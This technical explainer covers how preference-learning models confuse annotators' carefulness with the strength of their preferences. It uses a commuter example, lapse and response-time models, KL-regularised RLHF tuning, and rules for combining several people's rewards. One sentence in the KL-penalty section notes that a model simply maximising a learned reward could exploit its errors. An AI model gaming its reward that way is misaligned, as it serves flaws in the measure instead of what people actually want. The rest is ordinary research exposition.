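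In practice the weights are unknown, and a Boltzmann curve can adjust to fit the lapses. With equal numbers of 10-minute and 40-minute walking questions, the best Boltzmann fit to the lapsing commuter predicts 55% and 70%, respectively. Ruling out this fit by the same ten-to-one ratio takes about 240 answers. Estimating q with known-answer questions takes fewer answers, since 50 such questions give a standard error of about 0.13 for this commuter.

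Lapses can also distort trade-offs. A Boltzmann model fitted to the lapsing commuter's answers to the two ten-minute questions gives weights of (0.60, 0.38), a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2. A personal β cannot correct this, because it changes only the length of the weight vector.

Unlike β, q is a probability, so its value doesn't depend on the units of the reward. But estimating q accounts only for the random answers, and the attentive answers still identify only the effective weights.

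The method assumes that q is the same at all stakes, although people may well concentrate harder when more is at stake. It also assumes that rewards keep growing with the minutes saved. If saving 40 minutes mattered no more than saving 20, a careful person's curve would level off too. Lapses put the same ceiling on walking and riding questions, whereas rewards would probably level off at different heights.

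### Asking the same question twice

Under the Boltzmann model, repeating a question adds no new kind of information. If someone picks an option with probability p and answers independently each time, the two answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and p depends only on the effective reward. On the ten-minute walking question, a careful commuter's answers match 85% of the time and a noisy commuter's 54%. Someone just as careful who cared a quarter as much about everything would also match 54% of the time.

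Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, nonetheless use repeats to measure attention. In their lapse model, two answers match with probability

½ + q(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for attentive people who change their answer. They assume that δ is small and does not depend on how close the options are, and this assumption is what separates attention from preference. Independent Boltzmann answers would instead give δ = 4p(1 − p), which is 0.71 for a careful commuter's riding question and 1 for someone who is indifferent. The method therefore suits people who have a settled answer to each question, so that disagreement arises mainly between people.

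The formula also allows for only one lapse per pair of answers. If attention can lapse independently on each answer, an annotator with settled views and q = 0.8 gives matching answers 82% of the time instead of 90%.

Repeats are appealing in practice because they need no expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that checking an annotator's choices against known preference probabilities would take 100 to 500 samples on three of the four datasets they studied. Most comparisons in those datasets were close, and even an attentive annotator's choices on these look almost random.

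### Response times

Slow choices can mean that a person is being cautious or that the options seem nearly equal. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision times in psychology, describes a choice as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. On average the evidence moves towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in reward. The person decides when it reaches a boundary at distance b on either side, so a larger b means more caution. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

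P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = (b/v) tanh(bv)

The choice probability depends on the product bv, so 2b plays the role of β. The average time also depends on the ratio b/v, and the two formulas together determine both b and v. Suppose a commuter starts with b = 0.6 and v = 1:

| | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original commuter | 77% | 0.32 |
| Cares twice as much | 92% | 0.25 |
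| Is twice as cautious | 92% | 1.00 |

Caring more makes choices faster, and caution makes them slower, even though both have the same effect on the choices themselves.

Response times also remain informative when choices are nearly unanimous. With b = 0.6, raising v from 4 to 8 increases the probability of the better option only from 99.2% to 99.99% but halves the average time. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, and that using response times avoids this. In their main analysis, they treat the boundary as known and assume everyone has the same reward.

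In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) let preferences vary and estimate the boundary. They prove that choices and response times can identify a population's average preference even when each anonymous person makes only one choice. However, the result requires everyone to share one boundary, an assumption they equate with a common temperature. If caution varies, their estimate converges to the boundary of the least cautious people. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as the users of one annotation interface. With many answers per person, an analyst could presumably estimate a boundary for each person.

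In a test on 98 people's choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, the cosine similarity between the estimated and target preferences was about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without. The target was the average of the effective weights fitted to each participant, so more decisive participants counted more.

The formulas above fix the noise in the evidence at 1, which leaves another ambiguity. *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling* reports that researchers typically set this noise to an arbitrary value of 0.1 or 1. *An Overcomplete Approach to Fitting Drift-Diffusion Decision Models to Trial-By-Trial Data* explains that response times stay the same if the noise and all the other parameters, except the time spent on things other than deciding, are multiplied by the same amount. Doubling how much a person cares, how noisy their evidence is and how far away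 they set the boundary therefore changes neither their choices nor their response times. Response times can separate caution from strength of desire only if everyone's evidence is equally noisy.

van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, show how such a convention can mislead. They simulated 20 people performing a detection task, with a trait that affected only where each person set the threshold for reporting a signal. When they fixed the noise, the trait correlated strongly with the threshold, as it should. When they fixed the signal strength instead, it correlated most strongly with the noise.

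Reading time is another problem. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a constant delay before deliberation begins, but annotators take longer to read longer texts.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones, without modelling response times in detail. Ranking within each annotator keeps a habitually slow person from appearing to have weak preferences. It also discards differences in speed between annotators, so the method can improve estimates of one person's trade-offs but does not show which person cares more.

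In simulations, the method matched the performance of ordinary preference learning with 61–83% as much data. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the time they spent choosing. Asking annotators whether each preference was slight or clear raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

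Agreement among the four annotators of each comparison worked better, raising the score by 3 points. But using agreement to measure strength of preference assumes that people want roughly the same things. If half the annotators strongly prefer long answers and half strongly prefer short ones, they will often disagree, and the method will treat their preferences as weak.

### Money as a shared unit

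Adding prices to the routes gives all types a common unit. The analyst can fix the reward of paying one euro at −1 for everyone, so that β is the size of a person's effective weight on a euro. This convention has a meaning outside the model, and it keeps comparisons of β between types from depending on how the analyst measures walking and riding. A type with an effective weight of −2 per euro has twice the β of a type with −1.

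We can interpret this β as carefulness only if a euro matters equally to everyone, as with the cost weight in choice econometrics. If the unit is minutes or points instead, those must matter equally to everyone.

People can also state how strongly they prefer something, for example by naming the most they would pay for it. This is most useful when they rarely make mistakes, because their choices then contain little information about strength. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that even error-free comparisons of language model outputs can be insufficient to choose the better of two models. Two people can prefer the same response to every prompt but disagree about which model is better, because they consider different prompts important. No method that uses only their comparisons can choose the right model for both. Stated amounts could show how important each prompt is to each person,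 if people interpret the unit in the same way.

### Calibrating β on a given reward

In a calibration task, researchers tell people what to pursue, so the reward is known and β can be estimated directly. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues introduced this approach for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback. They gave simulated people known rewards in a gridworld and chose the β that made the simulated people's feedback most likely. They then held this β fixed while inferring an unknown reward.

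The twenty commuters could choose routes for a fictional client whose preferences the survey describes. If the noisy ten had a quarter of the careful ten's β on this task, carelessness would explain the whole difference in effective weights. If all twenty had the same β, the difference would come from the noisy ten caring less about their own routes.

That conclusion requires people to be as careful with the client's routes as with their own. They must also all care equally about serving the client, or the least motivated will look careless. Van Maanen and Miletić point out that a reward of 100 points may not be worth the same to every participant. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to adopt a given reward may be difficult in some settings.

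"The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types" estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot. For noisy simulated people, the fitted values led to better rewards than a default β of 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The model gives a choice that is worse by Δ under the true reward a probability of at most exp(−βΔ). For Δ = 2, this bound is 67% at β = 0.2 and 2% at β = 2, so with a high β one mistake can nearly rule out the true reward. A low β mostly makes the inference less certain.

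The advice to underestimate β rather than overestimate it does not apply to every mixture. When fixed-length weights kept the careful commuters' reward from growing, underestimating their β changed their inferred trade-off from 2 to 1.58.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, in which slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped especially when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback from careful people, while comparisons were more informative from noisy people. A fitted β did not help with simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the Boltzmann model describes that bias poorly.

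Later researchers have let β vary with annotators' expertise and the difficulty of the comparison. Horter and colleagues set a separate β for every comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. They trained models on data in which three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. With this adjustment, the models chose the unbiased answer more often than without it.

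This method relies on the language model's judgement instead of a calibration task. The test questions had an intended correct answer, which gave a standard for identifying bias. On matters of taste, the language model could mistake an unusual preference for a bias. β also depends on which answer the annotator chose, so the method weights data rather than modelling how people choose. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, a β of 0.9 for choosing A and 0.2 for choosing B would give the two answers probabilities of 86% and 40%, which add up to more than 100%.

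### Checking a reported set of types

An analyst with a set of inferred types can start with checks that need no new data:

1. Compare reward directions. Rescale each type's weights to the same length and measure the angles between them, resampling people to estimate the uncertainty. With the standard errors of 3 and 10 degrees found earlier for ten careful and ten noisy commuters, a difference of up to about 20 degrees is consistent with a single direction. If possible, use some of each person's answers to assign types and the rest to estimate directions, because sorting people by their answers exaggerates the differences between groups. For neural-network rewards, plot one type's reward gaps against another's over the same pairs of outputs and look for a rising straight line through the origin, as with two groups' weights in a logit model.

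2. Refit with personal temperatures, using the two-layer model, and try a version with lapses as well. If two large types merge with little loss of fit, the data give no good reason to report different trade-offs. Simulated data with known types can show whether the algorithm would recover real differences from the same questions. In simulations of this kind, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that recovery failed when noise dominated, and when there were many types with highly correlated rewards.

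3. Vary the normalisation. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires non-negative weights that add up to 1, which separates the weights from the temperature by convention. Under this convention, the earlier group with effective weights of (2, 2) appears more careful than the group with (2.5, 0), with a β of 4 against 2.5, but the order reverses if the analyst sets the largest weight to 1. A claim about which group is more careful should not depend on this choice. If the trade-offs or the type assignments change too, the normalisation or the prior is restricting the fit.

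4. Test the types on new choices with large stakes. The most useful questions are those on which the reported types favour different options by a wide margin. When the weights had a cap of 1, the careful commuters seemed to mind walking and riding equally. Offered either 20 minutes less walking or 30 minutes less riding, they would choose less walking 77% of the time, but the capped weights predict 27%. About five answers would typically favour the true weights by ten to one. A few questions in which one option is far better on every feature can also reveal lapses, if the share of people choosing it stays well below 100%.

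## What the confusion changes when the inferred rewards are used

Collecting extra data to determine a reward's scale is worthwhile only if the scale matters for the intended use, and often it does not. Skalse and colleagues give a general test, under which an ambiguity does not matter for an application if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. The test for scale is to multiply the reward by a positive number and check whether the result changes.

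### Planning, ranking and prediction

The confusion does not affect planning for one person, because doubling a reward changes neither the best policy nor the ranking of the options. Skalse and colleagues prove that doubling also preserves the ranking of gambles over trajectories, such as taking a route that is usually fast but sometimes blocked. The two false types of commuter, with weights of (2.4, 1.2) and (0.6, 0.3), both favour ten minutes less walking over 18 minutes less riding, so a planner would find the same best route for both. This holds only if the inferred trade-offs are right, and capped or fixed-length weights can make them wrong.

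The inferred rewards also predict choices reliably while people stay as careful as they were in the data. The noisy type's weights correctly predict that its members say yes to 65% of walking questions, whether they are careless or care little. The two explanations lead to different predictions if these commuters later choose a real route as attentively as the careful group. Careless people would then pick the shorter walk 92% of the time, while people who were already that attentive but cared little would still pick it 65% of the time.

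### Policies that stay close to a reference

Tuning a language model usually does depend on scale. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, a model that simply maximised the learned reward could exploit the reward's errors. Developers therefore look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is a response, π_ref is the model before this tuning, and λ is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy is

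π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that, for each prompt, the objective equals λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*), and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write β for 1/λ, but theirs is a training setting and has nothing to do with anyone's rationality level.

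Suppose an assistant recommends one of two routes that are identical except that one has ten minutes less walking. Before tuning, it recommends the shorter walk 20% of the time. After tuning on each type's reward, it recommends the shorter walk this often:

| Penalty weight λ | Careful type's reward | Noisy type's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

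With λ at 1, the noisy type usually gets the longer walk, although both types want the shorter one. Developers with a single reward can adjust λ until the results look right, but no single positive λ gives these two types the same policy. Their policies match if λ is 1 for the careful type and 0.25 for the noisy type. If the types had different trade-offs, developers would need a convention for comparing the sizes of their rewards in order to match their penalties.

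The size of a reward is a poor measure of its certainty, so the noisy type's smaller reward is not evidence of uncertainty that would justify weaker tuning. Data from ten thousand noisy commuters can reveal their shared trade-off very precisely, even though their effective weights are small.

### Combining the rewards of several people

Suppose five people have to share one choice between A and B. One has an effective reward gap of 3 in favour of A, and each of the other four has a gap of 0.6 in favour of B. Three simple rules give these results:

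| Rule | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Add the effective rewards | 3 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.6 | A |
| Give all rewards the same size, then add | 1 − 4 = −3 | B |
| Average the probabilities of choosing A | 47% | B, narrowly |

The first rule adds up β_i r_i, so it weights each person's reward by their carefulness. If all five people care equally, the first is five times as careful as the others and outvotes them for that reason alone. The same choices would result if all five were equally careful and the first cared five times as much, but then a rule that adds up strengths of desire should choose A.

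In a large population, differences in carefulness distort the sum only if they are correlated with differences in wants. The average of βr equals the average β times the average r, plus the covariance of β and r. If careful and careless people want the same things on average, the covariance is zero and the sum picks the right option. But annotators who judge text in a second language might be noisier than native speakers and also want different things from a chatbot.

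The third rule is the closest to standard RLHF, in which developers fit one reward to everyone's comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) treats the average choice probability as the target of this fit, with the same noise scale for every annotator. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the fit ranks responses by Borda count, which is how often a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative.

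In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) derive each person's influence on such a fit when the reward is linear and feature differences are normally distributed. The fitted weights are proportional to an average of everyone's effective weights, each multiplied by the person's average p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first option. This factor is small for people who choose consistently. With one feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, a person with an effective weight of 3 has about 2.5 times the influence of a person with 0.6, compared with five times in a sum. The influence of the most decisive people levels off because the factor shrinks only in inverse proportion to the effective weight, contrary to Aouad and colleagues' claim that these people drop out altogether in the limit.

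### Whether careful people should count for more

Aouad and colleagues argue for the sum. They want to maximise average utility and cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in support. In one of their examples, 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by a much larger amount. The standard fit chooses A however large that amount is, and they consider this a serious failure. But they assume the same noise for everyone. If the 30% didn't care more than the others but only chose more carefully, A would be the right choice. Harsanyi's theorem does not settle this either, because it supports a weighted sum of utilities but doesn't specify the weights.

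They describe the most consistent choosers as those who care most "or have the most informed opinion". These are different reasons for giving someone more weight. Being well informed matters if the question has a correct answer. Suppose the first of the five people answers correctly 95.3% of the time and the others 64.6%, and their mistakes are independent. If the first picks A, the other four pick B, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the log-odds for A are 3 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.6. The probability that A is correct is then about 65%, so adding is the right way to weigh the evidence on factual questions.

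Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, argue against adding raw rewards. Doubling one person's reward can change the policy chosen for the group, even though it leaves that person's best policy unchanged and so can't be detected from their optimal behaviour. They also cite the long-standing doubts of economists and philosophers about comparing utility between people. They therefore prefer rules that ignore scale, including versions of the Borda count that work on policies. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* also avoids the issue. It fits each person's reward with β set to 1, but uses the rewards only to rank candidate responses for a vote.

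Ignoring the scale of the rewards still involves comparing people. For example, rescaling each person's reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then adding the results, assumes that everyone has the same amount to gain. This assumption is reasonable if the aim is to give people an equal say, but it counts someone who barely cares as much as someone whose health is at stake.

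Weighting everyone equally also amplifies chance patterns in their answers. Someone who answers 30 walking questions and 30 riding questions by tossing a coin will typically get a fitted weight vector of length about 0.5, close to the noisy commuters' 0.67. Rescaling that vector to length 1 gives the random answers as much influence as anyone else's. Alamdari and colleagues leave out people who are indifferent between all policies, but an analyst with limited data cannot reliably identify them.

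Choice data alone cannot justify either rule, because adding assumes equal carefulness and rescaling assumes equal stakes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to choose between them based on the annotators' role. Annotators may supply evidence about facts, so designers can favour those with expertise. They may instead have authority as representatives of the public, so designers need a random or representative sample and should not treat disagreement as error. In a third role, annotators apply the designers' own standards to new cases. Coyne recommends splitting the task and using the appropriate model for each part. A developer could then weight judgements of factual accuracy by each annotator's reliability, measured with questions whose answers are known, and weight annotators equally on matters such as tone.

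### Why accuracy scores miss errors of scale

Benchmarks for reward models often report how many pairs of responses a model ranks correctly, and rescaling cannot change this number. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proves a version of this for a method that adjusts a shared reward model to each person's ratings. The method models rater j's score for a response, from 0 to 100, as

score = a_j × r + c_j + noise

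where r is the shared model's reward for the response, the slope a_j is the number of points the rater gives per unit of reward, and the offset c_j is the rater's score for a response with zero reward. It estimates a line for each rater by least squares and then pulls the slope and offset towards the population averages. The rater's own slope gets a weight of T/(T + V), where T is the variance of true slopes across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. A rater with few ratings has a large V and ends up near the average.

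If the adjusted slope is positive, the adjustment keeps responses in the same order, so it cannot change accuracy on pairs or which of several sampled responses scores highest. On ratings by 1,394 people in PRISM, accuracy was 68.34% both with one line for everyone and with a separate line for each rater. But separate lines reduced the typical error in predicting held-out ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%) and the log loss on pairs, which penalises misplaced confidence, by 5.7%. With fewer than five ratings per person, using one line for everyone was safer.

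Most of the improvement in predicted ratings came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. An offset measures how generous or harsh a rater is, and it cancels when the same person compares two responses, so this part of the gain is unrelated to reward scale. The slopes are more relevant but still ambiguous, because a shallow slope could belong to someone who cares little, avoids extreme scores or wants something other than the shared reward. The method also uses one noise level for all raters, so it does not measure how careful each rater is.

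If an analyst uses the careful type's weights to predict the noisy commuters' answers about walking, accuracy is 65%, the same as with the noisy type's own weights. But the log loss rises from 0.65 to 0.94 nats per answer, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each option a 50% chance.

A mixture with one careful type and one noisy type predicts everyone's answers well because both effective rewards are correct, so a good log loss is not evidence against false types.

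### Inferring a newcomer's reward from false types

For a single posterior sample, the average that Choi and Kim's DPM-BIRL uses to infer a newcomer's reward is

(1/Z) × [ α P(new data | r̂, η) r̂ + Σ_k n_k P(new data | r_k, η) r_k ]

where r̂ is the reward that best fits the newcomer's own data and the prior, n_k is the size of type k, α is the concentration parameter, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. If every type lies on the same ray, the types' part of this average does too, so false types do little harm to planning.

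False types cause more trouble when people's preferences also really differ. Suppose the population also includes ten careful commuters who mind riding twice as much as walking, with weights of (1.2, 2.4). A newcomer has the same trade-off but is careless, with weights of (0.3, 0.6), and answers 30 questions of each kind in the proportions expected from those weights. These answers are about 46,000 times more likely under the noisy type's weights of (0.6, 0.3) than under (1.2, 2.4), the weights of the commuters who share the newcomer's trade-off.

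With a concentration parameter of 1 and a standard normal prior, the estimate for the newcomer is about (0.55, 0.33). A planner would conclude that this person minds walking 1.6 times as much as riding, when they actually mind it half as much. If the planner could cut ten minutes from either one, it would cut walking, but the newcomer would prefer less riding.

The odds under a two-layer model would be close to even, because the 1.8-to-one evidence from 60 noisy answers nearly cancels the two-to-one advantage of the direction that twenty people share.

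### What a reported number of groups means

If a study reports five "value groups" in a population but its model gave everyone the same temperature, it has counted patterns of choice under that assumption. The true number of distinct reward functions could be higher or lower than five, because some of the groups may be spurious and the model may have missed others among people who are anonymous or whose choices are very noisy.

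Choi and Kim knew who had played each game of *Mario Bros*, so they could see that two of their types came from the same player. Researchers who sort anonymous annotators into five groups can't make that check. Unless the groups have passed other checks for false types, it is safer to say that the study found five patterns of choice, some of which may come from the same values.

The number of groups matters most when each group has equal weight. Suppose the ten careful and ten noisy commuters who mind walking more live alongside 25 equally careful commuters who mind riding more. A one-temperature mixture could produce three groups, two of which mind walking more. If each group had one vote, the 20 people in those two groups would outvote the other 25. Weighting the votes by group size would give the 25 the majority.
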